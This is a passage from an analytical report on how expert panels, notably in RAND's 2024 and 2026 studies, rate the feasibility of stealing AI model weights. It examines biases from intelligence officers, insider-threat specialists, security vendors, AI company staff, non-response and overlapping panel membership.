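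The problem's wording affected the intelligence agents more than the students. The agents were more willing to gamble when the problem mentioned deaths than when it mentioned lives saved, and they were also more confident in their decisions. Reyna and colleagues think that experienced people rely more on the gist of a situation, such as "some people will certainly die", and less on the arithmetic. When the researchers tested this explanation with an experimental manipulation, the students looked as biased as the agents.

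A panel could run into the same problem. "This attack has a 20 percent chance of success" means the same as "defenders have an 80 percent chance of stopping it", but the second sounds much safer. Panelists could give different ratings when asked about attackers' successes than when asked about defenders' failures. The experiment is only an analogy, though, because its participants received the probabilities and chose what to do, while panelists have to supply the probabilities themselves.

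The sample is also a poor match for the people a panel would want. Of the 36 in the intelligence group, 77 percent were special agents, 7 percent were officers and 16 percent were administrative staff. Neither account suggests that they had run operations against technology companies.

Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence, while Reyna and colleagues found that agents were more confident than students, but the studies measured different things and don't necessarily conflict. The Canadian analysts had time, colleagues and managers, and knew they would have to defend their forecasts. The agents answered abstract problems for an experiment. A RAND workshop falls somewhere in between, because panelists can question one another but nobody will hold them accountable for their accuracy years later. A former officer's confident tone in such a workshop is weak evidence of accuracy, and the Canadian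 analysts' good record does little to strengthen it.

### Insider-threat specialists and their cases

Insider-threat specialists often appear alongside intelligence officers on lists of experts, but they learn from different material. They study employees who stole secrets, committed fraud or sabotaged systems and were eventually caught.

Insiders who were never caught are missing from those files, and they were probably more careful than those who were caught. A specialist who has studied only the caught ones may think that insiders give themselves away more often than they do, and may underestimate a careful insider's chances. People who refused a bribe are mostly missing too, so a specialist who has seen many employees give in and few refuse may overestimate how often bribery works. These errors point in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

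Much of the theory in this field comes from such cases. According to Cyber Defense Magazine's *Why Companies Need More Than Technical Indicators to Identify Their Biggest Threats*, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers developed their "critical path" model of insider risk in 2015 after studying cases in the American intelligence community and the Defense Department. They concluded that offenders show observable signs before they act. That may well be true, but the usefulness of these signs also depends on how often honest colleagues show them. Offenders in secret government work may also differ from AI researchers, who usually haven't been through the same vetting.

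Warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying At-Risk Employees*, note that in many insider crimes, managers and coworkers had seen stress, disgruntlement or other problems in the offender, but nobody raised an alarm. They attribute this partly to people failing to recognize or record what they saw. Another reason may be that stress and disgruntlement are very common. After a theft, investigators ask the thief's coworkers what they noticed, but nobody asks about unhappy employees who stole nothing.

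Suppose that ten of a company's 10,000 employees would steal secrets, and that nine of those ten show a certain warning sign, as do 5 percent of the honest employees. Nine thieves and about 500 honest people then show the sign. It looks like an excellent predictor in the case files, where it appears in 90 percent of thefts, but fewer than one in fifty of the employees who show it are thieves.

Insider routes may still deserve high ratings, because an attacker may need to find only one person who will cooperate, while catching a thief requires finding the rare bad employee among thousands of good ones. Suppose that one in a hundred people with access to the weights would accept a bribe. If 20 people have access, the chance that at least one would accept is 18 percent. If 200 have access, it is 87 percent. On RAND's scale, those chances would rate a 1 and a 5, if the attacker could find the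 willing person without anyone else reporting the attempt.

That condition matters a great deal, and the two professions need each other to judge it. A former recruiter has some idea of how services find willing people and how often a bad approach gets reported. An insider-threat specialist knows what a company usually does with such a report. Neither can say how many people at a particular developer could copy the weights, so two panelists who pictured different numbers could give bribery very different ratings. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

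### Expert ratings of warning signs

*Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, 2019) gives the best account of how insider-threat specialists form their judgments. Thirteen experts rated 202 possible warning signs from 0 (no concern) to 100 (gravest concern). All had more than five years of experience in insider threat or related fields, and twelve had at least eleven years. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and through referrals from contacts or participants, so some experts may have shared training or opinions.

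Seven of the thirteen then ranked 45 cases each. Each case was just a list of two to five warning signs. One case that the researchers considered highly worrying combined resignation, extreme discontent, a strong reaction to sanctions, a backdoor and the transfer of a large amount of data. The researchers then tested how well different formulas predicted the experts' rankings.

| Information used to predict the rankings | Variation explained |
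|---|---|
| Number of warning signs | 26% |
| Experts' concern ratings for the signs, added up | 48% |
| Number of signs of each broad type, with a fitted weight for each type | 54% |
| A separate fitted weight for each sign | 76% |

The last figure is an upper limit and probably overstates how well its formula works, because a formula with that many adjustable weights can fit some of the noise in 315 rankings. The other figures are more informative. The experts plainly did more than count red flags, but their ratings of single signs still explained only about half of the variation in how they ranked combinations. A panel that rates attack routes one at a time could have a similar problem, because someone's ratings for bribery and for stolen credentials may not predict how that person would rate an operation that uses both.

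None of this shows whether the experts were right, because the cases were invented and had no outcomes to check. The researchers also left out protective factors, which make an employee less likely to do harm. A specialist might worry much less about a disgruntled engineer who had already complained openly and received a fair hearing.

The 2012 project had the same limitation. Greitzer and colleagues compared their model's assessments with those of human resources and management professionals and reported positive results. In both projects, the researchers judged a model by how well it matched experts' opinions. That may be useful to a company that wants a tool to imitate its best investigators, but it doesn't tell a panel organizer how accurate the investigators are. To measure that, the researchers would have needed cases with known outcomes, including employees who showed the signs and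 did nothing wrong.

### Why nearly everyone agrees about insiders

The experts agreed surprisingly strongly about insiders, given such weak evidence. In 2024, RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort. In 2026, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations were primary risks.

One possible explanation is that specialists in these threats persuaded everyone else. But only two insider-threat experts took part in 2024 and three human intelligence specialists in 2026, and those three may not have attended the workshop that ranked human intelligence first. Still, one person with a vivid story could influence a whole room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had a label for passages in which a participant's background or motivation seemed to determine what they considered important. It would have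 helped test this explanation, but they didn't report how often they applied it.

A simpler explanation is that insiders are the one threat outside ordinary hacking that everyone on a panel can picture. An AI researcher knows which colleagues could copy sensitive files, and a defender knows that an employee starts out past most of the company's protections. Experts from different professions can each see this danger on their own, without a security clearance, which makes their agreement more persuasive than if they were repeating a shared rumor. But they are reasoning from who has access, so their agreement doesn't show how often insiders steal.

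The experts in RAND's 2024 study agreed that insiders in general are a serious problem across many kinds of attack, but their opinions varied widely on the feasibility of particular human intelligence methods, such as extortion or placing a spy among job candidates. Their ratings of a single method can differ by several points.

In 2026, the human intelligence category was very broad. In their list of routes, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grouped social engineering with stolen credentials, and surveillance with hard-to-reach data. But when they labeled the discussions, they defined human intelligence to include social engineering, surveillance, insider threats and coercion. Their main example of the top concern was employees carelessly revealing secrets in conversations and conference talks. A defender worried about phishing, a manager worried about talkative researchers and a former spy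 worried about recruitment could all have contributed to the same finding.

The two studies aren't fully independent either. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both, and the second study reused much of the first one's framework. Before the 2026 workshop, participants completed homework that introduced the key definitions. This doesn't make their opinions wrong, but two separate panels that started without a supplied framework or definitions would have been better evidence.

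The studies also seem to differ on how capable an attacker has to be. In 2024, bribery scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2. In 2026, participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. The three human intelligence specialists may not explain the difference, because several other things also changed. A thief could now succeed by getting someone to talk, the category included former employees and casual conversation, and the experts may have answered on a yes-or-no scale. Any of these changes could have raised the ratings even if the experts' views on bribery stayed the same.

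## Security vendors and AI company staff: knowledge that comes with an interest

Some panelists have a stake in the ratings. A company that sells protection against phishing does better if customers believe phishing works, and an AI developer saves money if a panel decides some attack isn't worth defending against. Leaving out everyone with a stake would exclude many of the people who know how often attacks happen and how the developers' systems work.

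### Why vendors are hard to leave out

An ordinary company mostly sees attacks on itself. Security vendors run monitoring products in many customers' networks, which gives them a view that no single customer has, as Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, explain. ("TI" is threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers that helps others defend themselves.)

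Vendors also deal with attacks and false alarms every day. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, two of them at companies that run security for other organizations. A manager at one such company described phoning customers at two in the morning about critical alerts, which very often turn out to be false alarms. Someone with that job has a sense of how often an alarm means a real attack, which a former spy or penetration tester probably lacks.

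Other sources of information about attacks often draw on the vendors. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tracked a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members who shared information about attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that the group mostly collected what the industry already had. Independent research centers do their own investigations, but they have far less money and staff than vendors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot*. A panel without vendors would probably still depend on their data, because its members would have read the vendors' reports.

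### Inflated ratings and skewed coverage

An expert whose employer sells the remedy for an attack route may give that route an inflated rating, such as a 4 when the evidence supports a 3. The expert may sincerely believe the rating, since anyone who works on one kind of attack all day, among colleagues who do the same, can come to think it more dangerous than it is.

Vendors also have the most reason to investigate attacks that customers pay them to stop, so their experts may rate those attacks accurately but know very little about others. If few companies buy protection against extortion of their researchers, for example, few vendors will have records of it, and a vendor's expert may give it a low rating or skip it.

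A panel organizer can challenge an inflated rating by asking for the evidence behind it. Skewed coverage is harder to catch, because the expert's evidence may be sound for what it covers. The organizer can correct for it only by asking someone who has looked elsewhere.

### Which attacks vendors write about

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, took it as well established that vendors' reports inflate threats, and asked which threats the reports left out. They collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by vendors and 71 by independent research centers, and counted how many discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities.

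They reasoned that public reports are mainly advertising. A report on a clever attack against a famous victim demonstrates the vendor's skill to customers who can pay for protection, which activists usually can't afford. They drew on published statements, earlier research and an interview with one threat intelligence researcher to conclude that vendors prefer to report attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker.

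Only 82 of the 629 vendor reports, or 13 percent, discussed an attack on civil society, and 22 focused mainly on one. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. When vendors attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centers attributed more of these attacks to other governments, including Ethiopia's and Mexico's, than to those three.

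The 13 percent figure is weak evidence because nobody knows what share of attacks hit civil society. The case studies are more persuasive. Maschmeyer and colleagues found 57 vendor reports on APT28, the Russian state group, of which 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. But investigators who counted the targets of two APT28 phishing campaigns found that civil society made up 21 percent in one and 36 percent in the other. It ranked second in both, behind governments in the first and the military in the second. One of those counts came from a vendor. Five vendor reports covered Tropic Trooper, another group, whose targets included Tibetan activists. None mentioned civil society, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the traces of the attack.

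The most useful case for feasibility ratings is a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that ran from about January 2016 to July 2017. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated that the campaign cost only about $1,000 and judged that the attackers had basic technical skills. That is an OC1 budget, though the campaign lasted much longer than an OC1 operation. No vendor reported on the campaign. One published a report on the same attackers six months after Citizen Lab's, but by then they had become more sophisticated. An expert who learned about attacks mainly from vendors' reports could easily underrate what a cheap, simple operation can do, even though the usual worry is that vendors exaggerate.

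Maschmeyer and colleagues described the failures as ones of "omission rather than commission" and acknowledged that their data couldn't establish why vendors left these attacks out. Vendors may have known about them and chosen not to publish, or may never have seen them because the victims weren't customers. The researchers also acknowledged that independent reports have their own skew, toward civil society.

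The researchers had a stake too. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, whose reports supplied all three case studies, and the article recommends more independent research and more attention from charitable funders. They declared no conflicts of interest. Their stake doesn't make their counts wrong, and they published the dataset so that others could check it.

Other evidence complicates the finding. Bouwman and colleagues got access to the *paid* reports of two leading vendors and found that the most common targets in them were government and the military, then financial services, then civil society. The vendors release only a small fraction of their reports, as marketing, so they may have known more about attacks on civil society than their public reports suggested. If so, a panel would learn more by talking to vendors' analysts than by reading what the vendors publish. More recent industry reporting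 also gives civil society more attention. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites Microsoft's finding that charities and think tanks were the second most frequent targets of state-sponsored attackers in 2023. Still, *Civil society*, by the vendor Thales, warns that commercial reporting tends to focus on sectors that can afford to buy threat intelligence.

A leading AI developer can afford vendors' services and would be a prominent victim, so vendors' neglect of civil society doesn't carry over directly, but their preference for unusual techniques might. If someone stole model weights by guessing a password, the victim would care a great deal, but the theft would do little to advertise a vendor's skill.

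### How little two vendors' data overlap

One vendor's expert could speak for the industry if every vendor saw roughly the same attacks. Bouwman and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing the data that two leading vendors sold between 2013 and 2018. License terms normally keep such data from outsiders, but one of the researchers had access as an intern at an organization that subscribed to both vendors.

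The researchers compared indicators, which are traces that reveal an attacker, such as an internet address, a web domain or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Vendors use different names for the same hacking groups, so the researchers first matched the names and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track.

| Indicators compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses used by the 22 groups, on average | 2.8% |
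| Web domains used by the 22 groups, on average | 4.0% |
| Malicious files used by the 22 groups, on average | 2.5% |
| Vendor 1's indicators that Vendor 2 also had, August to December 2018 | 13.0% |
| Vendor 2's indicators that Vendor 1 also had, same period | 1.3% |

The highest overlap for any one group was 21 percent, for internet addresses. When both vendors found the same indicator, the second found it on average more than a month after the first, though this average is based on only 44 cases. Four large free lists contained less than 1 percent of the paid indicators.

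If the two vendors had found indicators independently, we could roughly estimate from their overlap that Vendor 2 had about 13 percent of everything there was to find and Vendor 1 had about 1.3 percent. The real shares may well be higher, because vendors with different customers should overlap less than they would by chance. But it would be surprising if either vendor saw most of what these groups were doing.

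The study is a limited guide to expertise. Attackers change addresses and files constantly, so two analysts could see entirely different indicators and still understand a group's methods equally well. The organization also subscribed to only some of each vendor's topics, though the topics matched across vendors.

Customers put little pressure on vendors to find more attacks. They paid between about $100,000 and $650,000 a year for the leading services, but the people interviewed worried more about wasting their analysts' time than about missing attacks, and they liked short, carefully chosen lists with few false alarms. A vendor can therefore succeed commercially while missing a great deal, so its success is a poor reason to trust its expert's judgment of what is rare.

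Two experts from different vendors should therefore add more to a panel than two from the same vendor. Readers of RAND's 2024 list can't tell how many companies its six industry experts came from.

### What unverified answers can do

Vendors' data is mostly confidential, so a panel may have to take an expert's word for what it contains. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, shows how much a few unchecked answers can matter in surveys that ask a sample of people what they lost to cybercrime and then scale the answers up to a whole country.

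In a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million, every dollar of claimed loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion. Researchers on a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total.

Exaggerated and understated losses don't balance out, because a person can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. Florêncio and Herley also cite an experiment in which the average of a crowd's guesses was too high for all six quantities tested, by between 59 and 1,365 percent. The median, or middle guess, was more accurate.

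This research doesn't test vendors' honesty, though it is sometimes relevant to arguments about it. Government agencies ran several of the surveys, and the arithmetic works the same way when nobody involved has anything to sell. However, Florêncio and Herley quote an earlier complaint that much security data comes from vendors or law enforcement agencies with "a vested interest in under- or over-reporting".

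RAND's scale prevents the worst of this, because no expert can answer 5,000. But the scale still has a floor, so if an attack really deserves a 1 for amateurs, any mistake must be upward. If four experts say 1 and a fifth says 5, the median is still 1, but the average is 1.8, which rounds to 2, and RAND's rule then places the countermeasures in the lowest security level. For attacks that really deserve a 5, mistakes can only lower the score.

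### The co-author from Pattern Labs

RAND's 2024 report is the clearest case of a vendor's involvement in this field. RAND disclosed in a footnote that one of the six authors, Dan Lahav, worked for the vendor Pattern Labs, and the other five worked for RAND.

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, announced $80 million in funding in 2025 and said that it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and had reached millions of dollars in annual revenue (Irregular, 2025). It tests how attackers could misuse AI models and how well the models withstand attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. It also protects models from cyberattacks, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m*. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that the company was founded in 2023 and also has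 government clients. By September 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) listed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as customers.

A company that sells security work to AI developers has an interest in the RAND report on how much security those developers need. The company employed someone who co-wrote the report, says that it helps define security frameworks, and presents the report on its website as a tool for developers' security teams.

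Having an interest doesn't show that it changed anything, and the direction of any influence isn't obvious. High ratings could increase demand for security testing, but a company that depends on a handful of AI developers also has a reason not to recommend measures that those developers would hate. RAND wrote that uncertainty about AI-specific attacks should be a major concern and that more research was warranted. Pattern Labs stood to benefit from such research, but any careful author with no such interest would have written much the same about attacks so new.

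Later success is weak evidence of motives in 2024, when the company was about a year old. RAND also had safeguards. Gifts from its supporters paid for the work, and its policy requires staff training, project screening and disclosure. Two named reviewers, one from another organization, critiqued the report.

Real evidence of bias might show that the scores moved toward Pattern Labs' interests after Lahav commented on them, or that his judgments differed from his co-authors' mainly on attacks that his company worked on. RAND published nothing that would allow either comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether there was bias. The question still matters for authors in particular, because they decided how much weight to give everyone's remarks.

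### AI company staff and the cost of security

The same test applies to the 14 interviewees who worked for leading AI companies at the time of the 2024 study. They outnumbered the six industry security experts. Their employers would have to pay for any countermeasures the companies adopted because of the ratings.

Some security measures would restrict employees' personal lives. The fourth of the five levels in the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes strict rules on international travel, a requirement to report relationships, reviews of social media use, and remote work only from approved locations. The fifth level adds living quarters on site. A researcher who rates how easily a foreign state could recruit a colleague may reasonably notice that a high rating could affect the researcher's own living arrangements.

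But these people also know the systems best, and they can tell when a proposed measure would stop work altogether or when employees would quickly find a way around it.

They don't all want the same thing, either. Eight of the 14 were senior security staff, whose departments could get larger budgets if the ratings were high. Research managers would lose time to the resulting restrictions. An executive might even welcome a demanding standard that smaller competitors couldn't afford. An organizer who knew only that someone worked for an AI company couldn't confidently predict whether that person's ratings would be too high or too low.

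The 2026 panel provides the best evidence of how the burdens of security affect the discussion. Measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture were highly controversial. Still, experts on both sides generally did not deny that the security was needed or that it would be burdensome. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the burdens for a particular organization.

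This is mildly reassuring about ratings. If cost had badly distorted people's judgment of the threat, those who disliked the measures would probably have argued that the attacks wouldn't work. Instead, they mostly accepted the danger and objected to the cost. That admission deserves extra weight when it comes from someone who would have to pay, just as people tend to believe a seller who points out a fault in the goods. However, the study doesn't show whether the people who stressed costs worked for AI companies. It also describes what experts said in general, so it could miss a half-point shift in their scores.

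A panelist who has to judge at once whether an attack would work and whether a defense is worth its price may understate the attack's chance of success to avoid paying for the defense. This suggests asking the two questions separately.

The 2026 study's "personal interest" label covers a participant's "background, expertise, or motivation," so it doesn't separate self-interest from knowledge. A hardware engineer who keeps returning to hardware attacks because of twenty years' experience would get the same label as one who has a hardware product to sell. Even a full count of the labeled passages wouldn't show how much of the panel's emphasis came from each.

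AI companies had another chance to influence the 2026 study when the team consulted attendees of the Frontier Model Forum about the draft. The team asked about missing or redundant attacks and measures, mistakes, and unclear definitions. This let the companies comment on measures they might have to pay for, and let people who knew the systems correct errors.

### Government staff, consultants and researchers

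Government experts have no product to sell, but their agencies compete for money and influence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that the two highest security levels might require government help, and advised companies considering those levels to explore partnerships with the national security community. High ratings for OC4 and OC5 could therefore mean a larger role for the agencies that employ some of the raters. An agency can also have the opposite interest if it uses a technique against foreign targets, because it would rather nobody took that technique seriously enough to defend against it.

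Consultants often have the same interest in the ratings as vendors. A retired intelligence officer who advises companies on insider threats gains from a high rating for bribery, just as a software company gains from a high rating for malware. A panel list that describes this person only as a former official would omit the more relevant job. The 2026 list has a similar gap, because its two experts in "security product management" could have worked for companies that sell security products or companies that buy them.

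Research organizations have interests as well. RAND paid for the 2026 study from its operating income and from philanthropic gifts and grants, and says donors have no influence over its findings. Its researchers may still benefit professionally when companies and governments adopt a framework they designed. As with Pattern Labs, readers can use that interest to decide which claims to check, but it isn't evidence that anything went wrong.

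### When opposed interests cancel out

An organizer might hope that the experts' differing interests balance out. If a vendor's expert rates an attack one point too high and an AI company's expert rates it one point too low, the average is right. Inviting both would then be better than searching for experts with no stake, who may not exist and might know less.

The two groups' biases cancel out only if the groups are about equally large and about equally biased. Suppose an attack should be rated 2, but fourteen AI company employees rate it 1 and three vendor employees rate it 3. The average is about 1.4, which rounds to 1. Under RAND's rule, the countermeasures then move to a higher security level, even though every rater was wrong by the same amount.

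Opposing interests also have to affect ratings of the same attack route to cancel out. A vendor of monitoring software might overrate stolen credentials, while researchers who dread travel restrictions underrate recruitment by foreign spies. The ratings could look balanced when averaged over the whole table, but a company that followed them would spend too much on monitoring and too little on the threat from spies. On some routes, everyone with an interest may have reason to err in the same direction. For example, a vendor and a developer's head of security could both gain from a high rating for software flaws.

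Panelists also have a reason to exaggerate if they expect the other side to do so, and both sides soon reach the ends of a five-point scale. If one group always answers 5 and the other always answers 1, the average depends only on how many people the organizer invited from each group.

Skewed coverage doesn't cancel out. If no vendor sells protection against an attack and no developer has thought about what stopping it would cost, nobody on the panel has a reason to push its rating up or down, and nobody may have studied it. The experts might all rate it 1 only because none of them has seen it.

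## Who agrees to take part, and who is missing

A balanced list of experts can still produce a lopsided panel, because many people on the list will decline and some who accept won't finish. Two studies of AI-assisted hacking provide the best public counts of these losses. Both recruited from much the same pool as RAND because they needed security experts willing to give numerical estimates about attacks, though neither study concerns stolen weights.

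Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) held a two-hour online workshop for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Experts estimated the chance that a crime group would succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help, based on the hardest exercise the model could solve from Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges.

| Stage of the malware study | Experts remaining |
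|---|---|
| Invited | 20 |
| Accepted | 11 |
| Attended | 9 |
| Answered every question | 7 |
| Answered every question and stayed in the analysis | 5 |

Two people dropped out beforehand for personal reasons, two had to leave after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The averages for the three hardest exercises therefore come from a quarter of the people invited.

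Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked much more of their experts. The experts considered ransomware attacks on small companies by OC3 groups, and estimated everything from the number of groups to the size of the ransom. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. The paper calls the nine a convenience sample, meaning they were included because they were available rather than to represent a wider group.

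Neither the method chapter nor the interview protocol of RAND's 2024 study gives the number of people invited, and neither does the methods appendix of the RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Readers can't tell whether the 32 people interviewed for the 2024 study were nearly everyone RAND asked or one in five.

### Who the organizers know

Some experts are missed before anyone sends an invitation. For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached people with an established track record or people who "have participated in similar studies". A track record is easiest to see when it's public, like those of academics, conference speakers and vendors' researchers. A state's offensive operators may have spent their careers hiding their role in their best work.

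For the malware study, Murray and colleagues looked for people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, and found them in think tanks, universities, research labs and government. That approach suited a question about AI and malware, but if it were used to choose a panel on stolen weights, it would miss most experts on burglary, bugging or recruiting spies, since few of them have had any reason to learn about AI.

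RAND's interviewers asked each expert who else to interview. Referrals can reach people who aren't on any public list, and a retired intelligence officer may be more willing to talk if a former colleague vouches for the project. But experts mostly recommend people they know. If an organizer starts with 18 people from AI companies and two insider-threat specialists, most of the people they recommend will probably also come from AI companies.

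Some experts are missing from every list of candidates. Members of crime syndicates know best how an OC3 operation works, but organizers have to rely on the people who investigate them instead.

### Permission, pay and willingness

For intelligence officers and state operators, the biggest obstacle to taking part is probably getting permission. Serving staff need their agency's approval, and former staff remain bound by secrecy agreements. Penetration testers have contracts that protect their clients, and AI company employees have confidentiality agreements. Operators whose past work may have been illegal have another reason to decline, because explaining a rating convincingly might mean admitting to that work.

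Some government experts take part despite these obstacles. RAND recruited six government specialists, and an employee of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency joined the malware workshop. Senior officials may find it easier to take part, because they have some freedom to decide whom they talk to, while someone who carried out a break-in last year would need permission. The experts RAND thanked by name include Anne Neuberger and Chris Inglis, who have both held top cybersecurity posts at the White House.

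Anonymity makes it easier for experts to agree to take part. RAND thanked 18 experts by name in 2024 and also thanked others who preferred not to be named. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left remarks unattributed and deleted their recordings after checking the transcripts. Participants in the malware study could choose whether to be named, and the nine published names appear to cover everyone who attended. Perhaps nobody minded being named, or perhaps the people who would have minded had already declined.

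Pay also affects professions differently. Murray and colleagues offered $200 for the two-hour workshop to those who could accept it. Experts on such panels may charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a study of language models as substitutes for human panelists. A university researcher can treat the workshop as part of the job, but a self-employed tester or a retired officer who now consults may lose money by attending.

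The ransomware panel took far more time. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, and in the first round had to give a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, a confidence level and a written reason for each. The experts then met online to discuss their answers and revised them. Murray and colleagues describe this as a commitment of weeks or months. Only 21 percent of those approached accepted, compared with 55 percent for the two-hour workshop. The workload is an obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, because the two invitation lists also differed.

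Experts' opinions about AI may also affect who takes part. Researchers at SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, led both studies. A security expert who thinks those risks are exaggerated might not want to spend weeks quantifying them, while one who is worried might feel a duty to do so. That would push ratings up. But a determined skeptic might also join to bring the ratings down. Neither study reports what the people who declined thought about AI, so the direction of any bias is a guess.

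### Leaving early and being left out

Some experts are also more likely than others to accept and then drop out. Someone who responds to break-ins for a living can get called away by one, which rarely happens to a policy researcher. A panel that meets in person, like RAND's in San Francisco, is also easier to attend for local AI company staff than for an official in Washington or London. Letting people contribute remotely, as RAND also did, partly solves this.

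The 32 people in RAND's 2024 study may not all have given ratings. The questions RAND listed for its first interviews cover attack routes, defenses, priorities and whether the expert would be willing to review drafts, but they don't include a request for scores. The scoring came later, so anyone with time for only one conversation probably had little influence on the ratings. RAND didn't publish how many of the 32 were still involved by then.

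Organizers make the final selection when they decide whose answers to use. In the malware study, Murray and colleagues excluded two experts only after conversations confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. That is reasonable, because answers to a different question don't belong in the average, but where to draw the line is less clear. They kept the answers of another expert who lowered the estimated chance of success with the easiest exercise from 75 percent to 30 percent after the discussion. That person may have made a similar mistake and caught it in time.

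In the ransomware study, one expert apparently ignored the starting value on the worksheet and gave a figure only a third as high, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. An organizer could call either response a misreading or an unusual opinion. It is safer to set the rule for excluding people before seeing any answers, and to publish the results with and without those excluded. People who have sat on similar panels are presumably less likely to misread the forms, so strict exclusions may favor them over first-time panelists with rarer experience.

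Experts can give ratings without explaining them. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts left 13 percent of the spaces for reasons blank on the ransomware worksheets. The most likely cause is tiredness after making so many estimates. On a panel about state operations, though, the blanks might come mostly from the people with the most experience of secret work.

### When refusals bias a rating

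A low acceptance rate biases a panel's average only if people's willingness to take part is related to the rating they would give.

Suppose an organizer invites 40 experts to rate bribery. Twenty would rate it 4 and twenty would rate it 2, so the whole group's average would be 3.

| Acceptance among those who would say 4 | Acceptance among those who would say 2 | Resulting panel | Average rating |
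|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 and 4 people | 3.0 |
| 30% | 10% | 6 and 2 people | 3.5 |
| 90% | 70% | 18 and 14 people | 3.1 |

The first two panels have the same overall acceptance rate, but only the second is biased. The third has the same 20-point difference in willingness as the second, but much less bias because most people accepted. In general, the bias equals the share of people who declined multiplied by the difference between the participants' average and the decliners' average. In the second panel, 80 percent declined, the participants averaged 3.5 and the decliners would have averaged about 2.9, so the bias is half a point.

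Low acceptance makes a large bias possible but doesn't prove that there is one. If nine of 43 experts take part and give an average rating of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, the average for all 43 could be anywhere from 1.4, if the other 34 would all have said 1, to 4.6, if they would all have said 5. Nobody expects anything so extreme, but the counts alone can't rule it out.

How an organizer should correct for missing experts also depends on whether those who take part are typical of their profession. Suppose intelligence officers rate bugging higher than software engineers do and are less likely to get permission to take part. If the officers who take part are typical, the organizer can recruit more of them or give their ratings more weight. But if only the most alarmed officers volunteer, either step makes the result worse.

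Organizers usually know the profession, employer and seniority of everyone they approached, so they can easily compare acceptance rates across these groups. This would show who is missing but not what they think, so organizers could also ask everyone who declines for a single rating and a reason. Many won't reply, but even ten answers would help. Organizers could also compare people who accepted at once with people who needed several reminders, assuming that reluctant participants resemble refusers more than eager ones do. That assumption is doubtful for experts whose agencies forbid them to take part, since reminders can't change whether they are allowed to accept.

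The malware study allows one such check because Murray and colleagues published individual answers. Two experts have answers only for the first two exercises, which is consistent with two having left after an hour. On the first exercise, their final estimates averaged 29.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for the five who stayed. On the second, they averaged 34.5 percent, compared with 36 percent. These averages give no sign that people with unusually high or low estimates left, but two people are far too few to settle the question. It also helped that the two came from different discussion groups, because the groups' estimates ended up far apart on the harder exercises.

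### The same names on several panels

Published names show that the pool of experts is small. The nine people listed for the malware study came from only six organizations, and several people appear in more than one study, sometimes in different roles.

| Person | Malware study | Ransomware study | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asher Brass-Gershovich | Participant | Co-author | A lead author of RAND's 2026 study |
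| Omer Nevo | Participant, from Pattern Labs | Co-author, from Irregular | Same company as a co-author of RAND's 2024 study |
| Adam Swanda | Participant | Co-author | |
| Pierre-François Gimenez | Participant and co-author | | |
| Eric Clay and Sevan Hayrapet | Commented on the workshop's design | Co-authors | |
| Mario Fritz | | Co-author | Co-author of *Scalable Delphi* |

A third of the malware workshop's participants went on to co-author the ransomware study, and one of them then co-led RAND's next study. The table doesn't show how many people gave ratings twice, because a co-author isn't necessarily a rater. Experts also influenced the ransomware study in other ways, such as helping to choose the scenarios and checking the starting values.

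The overlap is not improper, since few people know both security and AI well, and those who have done one such study are the obvious people to ask about the next. But inviting people because they took part in similar studies does increase the overlap.

Overlap between panels matters when readers treat agreement between studies as confirmation. Suppose two panels of nine people share three members, and the members' errors are otherwise unrelated and about equally large. The errors in the two panels' averages then have a correlation of one third. Averaging the two results fills 18 seats but is only as accurate as averaging about 13.5 independent people. That is fewer than the 15 who took part, because three of them are counted twice.

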